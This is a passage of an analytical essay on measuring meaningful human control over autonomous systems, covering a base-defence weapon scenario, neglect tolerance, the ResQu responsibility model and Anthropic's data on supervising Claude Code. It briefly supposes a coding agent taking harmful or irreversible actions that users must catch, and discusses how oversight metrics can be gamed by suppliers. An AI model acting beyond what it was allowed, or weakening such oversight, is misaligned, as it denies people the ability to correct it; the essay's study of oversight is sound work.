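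The base's confirmation step resembles the pattern in which a machine does the routine watching and a person takes over the difficult cases. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a pattern supports meaningful human control but doesn't guarantee it, and that the handover mustn't catch people by surprise. The lookout's three seconds are an example of a sound pattern failing in use.

A later set of patterns is more useful for writing requirements because each one specifies the mental state that the people in control need. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes these five patterns. The last column applies them to the base.

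| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need | A version for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs the machine during the event | An accurate understanding of the situation, a reliable link and enough time | The lookout confirms each attack |
| Distributed real-time | Several people share the task during the event | A complete understanding between them | The lookout watches the road while a colleague checks the delivery list |
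| Prior | People prescribe the machine's actions in advance | The ability to foresee the situations it will meet | The commander forbids attacks during delivery hours |
| Goal-based | People set a goal in advance and the machine chooses how to reach it | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | The commander tells the system to stop hostile vehicles |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machine coordinate when they need to | Justified trust, which builds up over time | The system raises its doubts early and suggests closing the barrier |

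Van Diggelen and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that designers need a compelling reason to use a pattern further down this list, because the later patterns require more sophisticated technology and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Such reasons include the usual obstacles to live supervision and a need for radio silence. Unpredictable and risky tasks are a reason to choose a pattern near the top. The researchers considered the last pattern, teaming, not yet feasible.

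Vehicles arrive at the base too fast for real-time control, but the traffic may be too unpredictable for control in advance. In the 2025 paper's example of the second problem, a person plans a drone's low-altitude route over a village to avoid sacred buildings. If the drone then meets a funeral procession that the person didn't anticipate, the person may have lost meaningful control, even though the drone is following its instructions. An unscheduled delivery could cause the same problem at the base.

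Two weapons in TNO's examples show what makes advance control plausible. Goalkeeper, a naval system that can fire autonomously at incoming missiles, uses its autonomous mode on open water, where targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm. Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for a specified type of radar and attacks it, flies for at most two hours, so its user has to foresee only what could happen in that time. A road to a base has neither advantage, because delivery drivers and attackers can use the same sort of vehicle and the system may stay on for months.

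The goal-based pattern requires even more. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply it to the "slaughterbots" of a 2017 awareness-raising film, fictional microdrones that kill people whose faces match a picture. The drone's operator would need to know how it treats lookalikes, bystanders and faces it can't see clearly. They think an operator is unlikely to know all this, so they conclude that the weapon is not controllable enough. The same standard would require the base's commander to know how the system scores a van with a broken headlight, a lost tourist or a nervous new driver. The prediction exercise in the table of requirements is meant to test that knowledge, but nobody has shown that it would work. Van Diggelen and colleagues say this kind of foresight and system understanding is far less well understood than awareness of a current situation.

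Elands and colleagues describe a scenario that shows how a fallback can fail. Drones carrying grenades are flying at a UN compound while refugees from a nearby village approach it on foot. The commander shoots down only the drones that aren't above the refugees, until she loses the video feed that shows her where the refugees are. She can keep shooting and risk hitting them, cease fire and leave the compound exposed, or switch the counter-drone system to fully automatic. She chooses automatic, relying on the designers' earlier decision that the system shouldn't attack drones flying above people. Elands and colleagues add that the human operator must take over if the system's model doesn't cover the situation. That is reasonable for a commander with a few minutes to think, but at the base it would hand control back to a lookout with three seconds, which the requirements were supposed to prevent.

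Sometimes no pattern will fit. TNO's 2023 chapter recommends restricting autonomy in contexts where moral issues demand human control, and states that for some systems there may be no morally acceptable context. If barriers and warnings can't give the lookout enough time, and the commander can't predict how the system treats local traffic, the derivation still gives a useful result, which is that the base shouldn't connect this system to a lethal weapon.

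### How much testing a threshold needs

For laboratory tests, van Diggelen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure. Experienced control is how much control people feel they have, which researchers can measure with questionnaires and interviews. Moral ability is whether the decision maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decision. Values evaluation checks whether the team's behaviour matched the person's moral values, for example by asking members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

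The three measures can disagree. A confident lookout might report plenty of control in a test with only three seconds per vehicle, so testers who used only a questionnaire would miss the problem. Lookouts who have just learned that they killed a delivery driver will also answer the values question differently from lookouts who still think they stopped a bomb, so testers could ask it before revealing who was in the vehicle. Moral ability comes closest to the time and judgement requirements, but van Diggelen and colleagues don't say how much ability is enough.

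The researchers tried their approach on a search-and-rescue mission after an explosion in a fictional town. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual version of the scene, where soldiers worked with dog-shaped robots that carried sensors but no weapons. Some said they valued meaningful human control but didn't want the extra work of approving many of the robot's activities. The researchers therefore added a requirement to limit the communication load, and suggested more control in advance as one way to meet it. Participants also said they felt less in control when they didn't know what the robot was doing out of sight. The exercise was good for discovering requirements, but eight people were too few to show that a team met one.

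The arithmetic for a pass-or-fail test is short. Let *p* be the true probability that a lookout succeeds in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. The lowest value they can't rule out satisfies

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

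At 95% confidence, eight successes in eight runs support a claim of only about 69% reliability, and 20 in 20 support about 86%. To support a claim of 95% reliability, testers need 59 runs without a failure, since *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

| Reliability to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Runs needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

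The judgement requirement has separate thresholds for harmless and hostile vehicles, so it needs 59 perfect runs for each type, or 118 in all. Lookouts who are right 97% of the time exceed the requirement, but they have only about a one in six chance of completing 59 runs without a mistake. If the testers want to allow one mistake and still support a claim of 95% accuracy, they need 93 runs for each type.

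These numbers hold only if the runs are independent and resemble the real use. Fifty-nine runs with one lookout, who learns what the staged vans look like, provide much less evidence about the roster than one run with each of 59 lookouts. Runs in clear weather provide little evidence about fog. Testers can run the scoring software by itself millions of times overnight, but every run with a lookout takes up that person's time, so thresholds for human control tend to take much longer to demonstrate. This is also a reason to prefer designs that rely less on human control, such as a barrier, because engineers can measure where it stops a vehicle without recruiting anybody.

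A standard list of thresholds is unlikely to appear soon. In his own summary of the TNO chapter, Van Diggelen (2023) suggests that research on meaningful human control may still be at an early stage. He compares the subject to safety research, which developed training programmes, legal norms and technical standards over many years. A later NATO symposium was still calling for robust evaluation metrics.

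### Changing the scenario

Small changes to the use case change the requirements. Suppose the base replaces its experienced lookouts with soldiers who have had two hours of training. The wording of the time requirement can stay the same, but the old test results no longer show that the base meets it, because they came from different people. If the new lookouts need nine seconds and the barriers provide ten, the margin is one second. The base would have to slow the traffic further or add a requirement about who may sit at the screen.

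Suppose instead that the system raises a barrier that stops the vehicle without seriously hurting the driver. A mistake would delay a delivery driver by ten minutes, so a threshold of 95% for harmless vehicles might be acceptable. The rule about doubt could reverse, so that "unsure" means "stop the vehicle", because the guards can apologise afterwards. The lookout's critical decision point could also move to after the system acts. Instead of confirming in three seconds, a person might have to inspect each stopped vehicle and release it within ten minutes. The hazard analysis would still be needed, because the barrier might stop an ambulance.

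Guarding an embassy in a city centre would change the requirements more. The people with a stake would include diplomats, visitors, protesters and pedestrians, and the host country's police may have a say in who can use force. A shot that hits the right vehicle could still kill people on the pavement, so the judgement requirement would have to cover bystanders as well as drivers. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that armed forces might restrict weaponised land robots to open battlefields and ban them in urban areas, where civilians are more likely to be present. On that view, the embassy should remove the band above 70% in which the system attacks by itself, and require human approval at every score. Vehicles on the road to the base move too fast for this to work there, but city traffic is slow. A car approaching the embassy at 10 km/h takes about fifteen seconds to cover 42 metres, which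 is enough for a lookout who needs six seconds.

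## Can one formula measure human control in every use case?

Moving the system from the base to the embassy changed most of its requirements, so a formula that gave comparable numbers in both places would save a lot of work. Christopher Miller proposes "ethical neglect tolerance", which adapts a measure of how long people can leave a robot alone. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, of Tel Aviv University, instead calculate how much of an outcome depends on the person. Either formula can be written without knowing the use case, but somebody has to describe one before calculating a number, and that number can still mislead.

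### Neglect tolerance

Neglect tolerance comes from research on how to save human attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define it as how long a robot can go without a user's attention before its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum.

They illustrate it with a simple robot in a field of trees and rocks. The user gives the robot a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. On any one trip, its effectiveness drops all at once, because it moves at full speed until it stops. A smooth downward curve appears only when researchers average over many trips.

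Suppose that the averaged curve is exponential. If performance starts at *P*₀ and decays at a rate *k*, then after *t* minutes without attention it is

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀e^(−*kt*)

If *m* is the minimum that people will accept, the neglect tolerance *T* is the time at which the curve reaches *m*:

*T* = ln(*P*₀/*m*) / *k*

A hypothetical warehouse robot makes 95% of the best possible progress while somebody attends to it, so *P*₀ is 0.95. The last column of the table assumes that each robot needs two minutes of attention to return to its best performance.

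| Decay rate | Minimum | Neglect tolerance | Robots one person can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a minute | 0.80 | 8.6 minutes | 5 |
| 2% a minute | 0.90 | 2.7 minutes | 2 |
| 20% a minute | 0.80 | 52 seconds | 1 |

The robot is the same in the top two rows, and its neglect tolerance falls by more than two thirds only because its owner has decided that 0.80 isn't good enough. In the bottom row, the robot might have moved from an empty corridor to a crowded one, since Olsen and Goodrich expect the curve to change with the density of obstacles.

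Olsen and Goodrich use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person can operate at once. It equals one plus the neglect tolerance divided by the time each robot needs from its operator. They warn against pursuing neglect tolerance for its own sake, because an owner could raise it just by slowing the robot down so that it takes longer to reach the next tree.

Users affect the score too. Researchers can put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. They can also watch people use the robot and time how long it runs before it fails or the user gives a new instruction. Olsen and Goodrich consider the second method more realistic, but people who don't trust the robot step in sooner, so the same robot gets a lower score.

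In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured some of these curves. Forty students with no experience of the robots guided simulated ones through mazes. The researchers also gave them arithmetic problems and a second robot to manage, and stopped them from controlling each robot for set periods. Performance was the robot's progress towards its goal as a share of the progress possible at top speed. In mazes of moderate complexity, a robot following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40% after 30 seconds of neglect. Robots that students steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, were at or near zero by then.

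The researchers then repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris between turns. In the simulator, waypoints had been clearly better than junction-by-junction instructions. In the building, the junction-by-junction robot performed better while people attended to it, though its performance declined faster when they didn't. The real robot's estimate of its position was often uncertain, so waypoints on the map ended up in the wrong places. The ranking of the two control methods therefore changed between the simulator and the building, with the same formula and much the same task. Crandall and colleagues caution that their values apply only to operators with similar skills.

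People need time to catch up when they return to a robot, and its performance may keep falling while they do. Crandall and colleagues therefore define neglect tolerance as two numbers, the time people can spend away and the time they need when they come back. If catching up takes a minute, the warehouse worker in the top row of the table has to return after 7.6 minutes, not 8.6. In the bottom row she can't leave at all, because the robot's performance would fall below the minimum before she understood what it was doing.

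### From poor performance to hazards

Poor task performance can be harmless, as when a robot waits behind a tree for an hour, and a weapon that destroys every target it selects can still kill the wrong people. Miller therefore proposed replacing task performance with the likelihood that a system enters any of the agreed hazard states. Ethical neglect tolerance would be the time people can leave the system alone before that likelihood passes an agreed limit.

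For the base, one hazard state would be an attack on a harmless vehicle. Suppose that without a lookout the system would make such an attack once in every 100 hours on average, at random times. The probability of at least one attack in *t* hours is then

*h*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/100)

If the agreed limit is 1 in 1,000, the ethical neglect tolerance is six minutes. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 it is 36 seconds. (The attack rate and both limits are invented.)

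The idea is useful because it makes people write down what they are afraid of and gives them a limit in minutes, which a commander can use to plan a roster. But it relies on an assumption from robotics that doesn't suit the base: that a person fixes the problem by paying attention. A robot stuck behind a tree recovers when its user gives it a new direction. But if a lookout glances at the screen after six minutes, sees nothing wrong and turns away, the next six minutes carry the same risk as the last. Over the 240 intervals in a day, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 21%, even if the base never exceeds its limit.

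The base could partly deal with this by choosing earlier hazard states, such as "a harmless vehicle is within 200 metres and scores above 5%". Somebody can still correct the situation at that point, so attention is useful. This state would also occur much more often than a wrongful attack, which would make the tolerance shorter and easier to measure. However, the lookout must still be able to respond in time. A tolerance of six minutes won't protect the delivery driver if the lookout needs six seconds to respond and has only three, so ethical neglect tolerance has to be used together with the second number in Crandall and colleagues' pair.

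More fundamentally, a system that could never enter a hazard state would have unlimited ethical neglect tolerance even if nobody could switch it off. The measure therefore shows how often people need to exercise control, but not whether they have any. That is useful for writing a requirement, such as "a trained lookout shall check the screen at least every six minutes." Douer and Meyer's model comes closer to measuring whether the lookout can change anything.

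### The human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of the variation in a system's actions is due to the person. They measure variation with entropy, a quantity from information theory that describes how uncertain an outcome is. If each possible outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

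*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If one of two outcomes happens 95% of the time, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

Let *Z* be the action that is finally carried out, and let the *Y* terms be everything the automation contributes, which means what it senses (*Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ), what it concludes (*Y*ₐ) and what it selects (*Y*ₛ). The person's share is

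Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁…*Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action once an observer knows everything the automation did. Douer and Meyer assume the machinery adds no noise, so they attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person. A score of 0 means the automation fully determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of the automation.

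The formula becomes simpler when software gives yes-or-no advice, *Y*, and a person makes the final choice, *X*:

Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The manager with the final say over whom to hire might follow the software's advice 95% of the time, whether the advice is yes or no. If the software recommends half of the applicants, she accepts half overall, so *H*(*X*) is 1. Given the advice, we can predict her decision with 95% confidence, so *H*(*X* | *Y*) is 0.29. Her share is 0.29 / 1, or about 0.29.

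That seems a fair description of somebody who mostly agrees with a computer, but it also matters which recommendations she overrules. Suppose there is a right answer for each applicant and the software finds it 95% of the time, with its errors split evenly between yes and no. If she reads every application and overrules exactly the mistaken recommendations, she is always right and scores 0.29. If she reads nothing and overrules one recommendation in twenty at random, she is right about 90% of the time and also scores 0.29. If she tosses a coin for each applicant, she is right half the time and scores 1, the maximum.

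Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that the coin-tosser does determine who gets hired, and that they set out to measure causal responsibility, not good judgement. They assume that meaningful human control requires the person to have some causal responsibility for outcomes. This makes a share above zero necessary for meaningful control but doesn't make it sufficient. On that reading, a low score is a reason to suspect that control may be nominal, while a high score is only weak evidence that control is meaningful.

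Even a low score needs careful interpretation. If the software were right 99.9% of the time and the manager caught every mistake, she would score about 0.01, because the score is an average over all cases and entropy gives no extra weight to the one in a thousand where her decision mattered. Boardman and McNeish list resilience among the usual reasons for involving people in military AI, but someone who is there to take over when the system breaks will score close to zero while it works normally.

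The formula also fails on the clearest example of nominal control, a lookout at the base who confirms every prompt. Every prompt then leads to an attack, so the outcome has no entropy and the formula divides zero by zero. Analysts who notice the problem could agree to define the result as zero.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final choice to an operator. They describe each party's ability by its sensitivity, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target in what that party can observe. In their example, one object in five is a target, and the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. The operator's share drops below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times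 the operator's. The operator still makes the final choice in all these cases, so the results support Douer and Meyer's complaint that a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading.

They also find that the share can be the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator objects, because the model leaves out time. This is a serious omission for the base, because if the lookout does nothing for three seconds, the driver survives only if the weapon has to wait for approval. Douer and Meyer acknowledge the gap and want future versions to include the time a decision takes.

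### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

The weapon example shows what a rational operator would do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments on what people actually do, in which students played quality inspectors.

Sixty students took part in the first experiment. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to decide whether each one belonged to a group of short, intact items or long, defective ones. The groups overlapped in height, so the students couldn't be certain. A light showed how an automated aid had classified the item, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

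The researchers changed how much the groups overlapped to give half the students a low sensitivity of 1 and the other half a high sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with two aids. One had a sensitivity of 1 and classified 69% of items correctly, and the other had a sensitivity of 2.3 and classified 87% correctly. Students completed 100 trials with each aid, the first 50 mainly for practice.

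The table compares the share a rational person would have with the share that the students' choices revealed. The last column gives the students' ratings of their own contribution, averaged over three questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student | Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
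| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The four conditions rank in the same order in all three columns, which is good evidence that the model describes something real about how people combine a machine's advice with their own judgement. The students had a reasonable sense of how much they contributed, although their ratings seem to have depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on their measured share.

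The theoretical shares are less reliable as predictions of size. The predicted share for less accurate students with the accurate aid was 12%, but their measured share was 46%. Douer and Meyer put this down to students overestimating their own ability. The students and the aid together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the aid alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. Using the measured share as a score for human control would rank their 46% above the predicted 12%, even though they would have caught more defects at 12%.

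The second experiment involved 30 students, all with low sensitivity, and two aids with a high sensitivity of 2.3. One aid was set to suit the students' payoffs. The other was set to miss almost no defects, even if that meant many false alarms. It caught 99.6% of defects but also showed a red light for 65% of intact items, so its red light was right only about half the time. The model predicts a share of 12% with the well-set aid and 73% with the other, because a rational person relies less on a machine that isn't set to suit her payoffs. Douer and Meyer report that the model's predictions correlated strongly with measured and felt responsibility across both experiments.

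The prediction of 73% shows a problem with writing the operator's share into a contract. If a buyer required that "the operator's share shall be at least 50%", a supplier could comply by making the alarm go off too often.

The participants were students, mostly in engineering, who had up to 30 seconds to judge a rectangle and could lose only a few points. The results are weak evidence about a lookout who has three seconds to make a judgment with a life at stake. But they show that researchers can compute the measure from people's recorded choices, which no one has shown for ethical neglect tolerance.

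### What the use case has to supply

Before engineers could put a number on either measure for the base, they would need the following.

| Input | Measure that needs it | What the base would have to decide or find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Ethical neglect tolerance | Which states count, and whether a hostile vehicle at the gate counts as much as a dead driver |
| Minimum or limit | Both forms of neglect tolerance | The lowest acceptable performance, or the highest acceptable likelihood of a hazard |
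| Decay curve | Both forms of neglect tolerance | How performance or risk changes while nobody attends, in this traffic and weather |
| Time needed on return | Both forms of neglect tolerance | How long a lookout takes to understand the situation and act |
| Probabilities | ResQu | How often the system gives each kind of advice, and how often lookouts act on it |
| Sensitivities and payoffs | ResQu, for predictions before the system is in use | How well the lookout and the software can tell vehicles apart, and how bad each kind of mistake is |

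Some of these are facts that testers could discover, but others are moral choices, which are easy to miss once they are inside a formula. In Douer and Meyer's model, for instance, the payoff for killing a harmless driver is one term in a ratio, next to the payoff for letting an attacker through.

The probabilities can change the result substantially. Suppose the manager still follows 95% of the software's advice, but it now recommends only one applicant in twenty. Of 2,000 applicants, it recommends 100, and she accepts 95 of them. It rejects 1,900, and she accepts 95 of those too. Half the people she accepts are now her own choices, and her share rises from 0.29 to 0.63, although she agrees with the software as often as before.

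Analysts must also decide which cases to count. Imagine that 1,000 vehicles approach the base. The system ignores 950, attacks 10 without asking, and prompts the lookout about the other 40. The lookout approves attacks on 20 of those, without regard to the scores. The lookout's share is 1 over the 40 prompts, but about 0.21 over all 1,000 vehicles. Both figures are correct, so the supplier could advertise the higher one while a critic publishes the lower.

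Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the probabilities stay stable, but they change while a lookout is still learning, so even good data can go out of date. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles, and treating it with caution if it doesn't. They also point out that a rough ratio of human to machine ability is often enough to narrow the answer to a useful range. The model seems best used as an early check on whether a planned human role is likely to matter.

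*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) named the enormous range of applications as the main difficulty in defining such metrics. Neglect tolerance and ResQu don't remove that difficulty. Like an average, they can be calculated the same way everywhere, but the results can't be compared across applications without explaining what they measure. For example, an average waiting time in a hospital can't be compared with one at a traffic light without knowing what people were waiting for.

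Nobody appears to have published an ethical neglect tolerance for a real system. Crandall and colleagues could repeatedly leave a robot unattended for a minute because they lost only time. Testers can't leave an armed system alone until it attacks a harmless vehicle, so they would have to estimate the risk in simulation and choose how the simulated drivers behave. It would be safer to start with a tool that scores job applicants, because testers could run it unattended on old applications and measure how long it took to reach an agreed hazard state, such as rejecting ten qualified people in a row.

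## Why does the same number mean different things in different use cases?

A lookout who answers a prompt in four seconds is too slow at the base, where the vehicle is three seconds away, but has time to spare at the embassy. Testers could measure the response time equally well in both places, but the result would show a lack of control only at the base. Use cases differ in why people are involved, when they can act, how long they have, how common and serious mistakes are, and who the operators are, and any one of these differences can change what a number means.

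### What the control is for

According to Boardman and McNeish, the usual reasons for involving people in military AI are performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. A hospital might share several of these reasons. Suppose its software looks for tumours in scans, and a radiologist changes 2% of the findings.

When a doctor overrides diagnostic software on 2% of scans, the meaning of that rate depends on why she is there. If she is there to improve performance, 2% is excellent if those are exactly the software's errors, and poor if the software is wrong on 10% of scans. If she is there for resilience, the 2% is almost irrelevant, because the hospital needs to know whether she can still read scans by herself when the software fails. If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, the hospital needs to know whether she looked properly at the other 98%.

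People may also disagree about what they are trying to control. Roff and Moyes ask whether meaningful human control applies to a technology itself or to the wider situation in which people use it. A driver who succeeds in 99% of takeovers has a good deal of control over her car. But parents at a school on her route may care more about whether the council can keep such cars off their street, which the 99% figure doesn't measure.

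### When people can act

People can exercise control long before a machine acts, and some can do so long afterwards, so a metric designed for one stage of a system's life may be useless at another. The AutoPractices toolkit covers nine stages in the life of a military AI system, from before development to review and retirement.

For example, in a second fictional scenario from the proceedings of the Berlin workshop, an armed ground robot enters a tunnel, where it cannot communicate with the people outside. NATO also included an armed robot in a tunnel among the scenarios in HFM-330's final report.

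The robot can't send its operator a prompt from underground, so her response time in a test doesn't measure her control over it, even if she answers in two seconds and the lookout needs six. Training her to answer in one second wouldn't give her more control.

Any control people have over this robot comes from the constraints they set before it goes in. They can limit where it goes, how long it stays, whom it may attack and what it does when the situation is unclear. Testers would therefore need to measure how reliably the robot stays within those limits and how well the commander can predict what it will do. They could also record the age of the commander's information about who is in the tunnel, because an hour-old report might justify a constraint that a week-old report would not.

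Control after the event needs its own measures. Suppose a bank's software blocks a customer's card at 9 p.m. and an employee unblocks it at 9 a.m. The twelve-hour delay is annoying but perhaps tolerable, because the employee can still reverse the decision. If the robot shoots the wrong person, someone who reviews its records twelve hours later can find out who was responsible and change the rules for the next mission, but can't reverse the shot.

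### How long people have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. The median turn, or stretch of work before stopping, lasts about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

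A user who needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the agent would use up almost half of a typical turn, but less than 1% of a 45-minute one. A driver who took 20 seconds to react at 100 km/h would travel more than half a kilometre in that time. The length of a turn is only an upper limit on the time available to stop the agent, since it could delete an important file in the first second.

Dividing the time people need by the time they have gives a number that is easier to compare across use cases. The lookout who needs six seconds scores 2 at the base and 0.4 at the embassy. In any use case, a score above 1 means the person is too late. Below 1, the ratio is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how much people's times vary or whether they make good decisions. It also can't be calculated for the tunnel, where the operator has no time to intervene, because that would mean dividing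 by zero.

### How common and costly mistakes are

The tunnel robot's claimed recognition accuracy is 99.95%. Suppose this means a false-match rate of 0.05%, so that the robot mistakes one in every 2,000 harmless people for a target. If it meets *n* harmless people, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.9995ⁿ

The last column below shows what share of all matches would be correct over many missions if one real target were also in the tunnel each time and the robot always recognised him.

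| Harmless people the robot meets | Chance of at least one false match | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 63% | 50% |

A match is strong evidence that the robot has found its target when there are ten harmless people in the tunnel, but when there are two thousand, a match is no more likely to be right than wrong, even though the robot's accuracy is the same. Every match is wrong if the target has already left.

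"99.95% accuracy" could also mean that the robot classifies 99.95% of all people correctly. A robot that never recognised anybody would be harmless but useless, yet by this measure it would score 99.95% in a tunnel with one target and 1,999 other people.

A commander can use the false-match rate to set a constraint. If she accepts a 1% chance of a false match on each mission, the robot must stop using force after it has examined 20 people, because 1 − 0.9995²⁰ is just under 1%. This gives her a form of control that works without a radio link. But the calculation is too optimistic if the errors aren't independent, for example because poor light affects the robot's view of everyone in the tunnel. And if the supplier measured 99.95% with clear photographs, the true rate underground could be much worse.

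The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after a mistake. An office door that wrongly opens for one stranger in 2,000 may be good enough, especially with a receptionist behind it. The same rate is far more serious for a robot that shoots one harmless person in 2,000, even though an engineer could use the same camera and software in both.

### Who the operators are

Claude Code's users show how much the operator can affect a number. By default, they must approve each action by hand, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the program while it works.

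Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Experienced users therefore approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, so it isn't obvious whether they have more control or less.

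Anthropic thinks these users still supervise the program, but in a different way. New users check each action first, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the program work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, especially since some of the new users' approvals may give them only nominal control.

But the two rates don't show that the same people, or even the same sessions, combine automatic approval with close monitoring. Suppose experienced users interrupt only 5% of turns in the 40% of their sessions that use automatic approval, and about 12% in the rest. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, the average is still 9%. Experienced users would then monitor automatically approved sessions no more actively than beginners monitor theirs, and the extra interruptions would all come from sessions where experienced users were approving actions themselves.

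The experienced users may also be unusual people doing different work. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that the default settings push new users towards approving each action, so part of the change may come from the product's design.

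Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the program. Anthropic used Claude to group the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the program was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% users had received enough help to continue by themselves. The program also stops to consult the user, for example to offer a choice between approaches or ask for confirmation, so a supervisor can influence the work without interrupting it. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

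Anthropic's figures for its own staff moved in the opposite direction. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the program's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users needed to intervene less. So a rise in interruptions may mean active monitoring, and a fall in interventions may mean better software. Both interpretations could be correct, but a company could also interpret almost any change in these numbers favourably.

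Researchers would have to know how many harmful actions experienced users miss to learn whether those users have more control. In an invented example, two users each supervise an agent through 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. The first reviews every action by hand, gets tired, and rejects only three of the harmful ones. The second uses automatic approval and stops six, but four of those six damage some files before they are stopped.

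If the files have backups, the second user does better. She notices six harmful actions and can repair the damage, while the first user prevents only three. If the agent is working on a live customer database without backups, the first user does better, because the second prevents only two harmful actions in time. Both users' approval and interruption rates are the same in the two cases, so fewer approvals with more interruptions can mean more control when people can undo the agent's actions, and less when they can't.

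Most of the actions Anthropic studied seem to be of the first kind. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent) made through its public programming interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the percentage doesn't measure how much damage they could do. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results before release. Anthropic cautions that supervision may change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

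Even the number of actions with a human involved is uncertain. Anthropic estimates that 73% of the tool calls had a human in the loop in some way, but Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. This happened partly because some text came from people who weren't steering the agent, such as a user whose message the agent was moderating and who may have had no control over what it did.

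Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval for every action, because this could slow people down without making them safer. It suggests they focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its argument is still reasonable for work that people can test and undo, but the data provide little support for extending it to a hospital or a weapon.

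### Can a developer choose an easy test?

If every use case needs its own metrics, a developer may be able to choose a convenient one. The tunnel robot's supplier could test it in an old mine with ten volunteers, where the expected chance of a false match is 0.5%, and then truthfully advertise that the robot met a 1% limit. If an army sent the robot into tunnels where two thousand people were sheltering, the result from the mine would not show that the risk to them was low.

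Tailored metrics also make comparisons harder. One carmaker might report that alert drivers on dry roads took over successfully 99% of the time, and another that distracted drivers in snow did so 92% of the time. The second car could easily be better. A universal test would at least let buyers compare the cars under the same conditions.

Buyers can still compare products when metrics are specific to the use case, because they mostly need to compare products for the same job. An army that wants a tunnel robot can describe the tunnels and the people likely to be in them, then give every supplier the same test. It should keep some test scenarios secret so that suppliers can't design for them. Comparison remains a serious problem for a regulator that has to oversee cars, hiring tools and coding agents, because no single test would suit all three.

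Such a regulator could use the same headings across use cases but set metrics and thresholds for each one. The headings could be HFM-330's six dimensions. The table shows how this might work for three of them.

| Heading | Lookout at the base | Robot in the tunnel | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds left when the lookout answers | Age of the commander's information when the robot goes in | Delay between a harmful action and the user stopping it |
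| Ability to affect the system | Share of "no" answers that prevent an attack | Share of test runs in which the robot stays within its limits | Share of harmful actions that users prevent or reverse |
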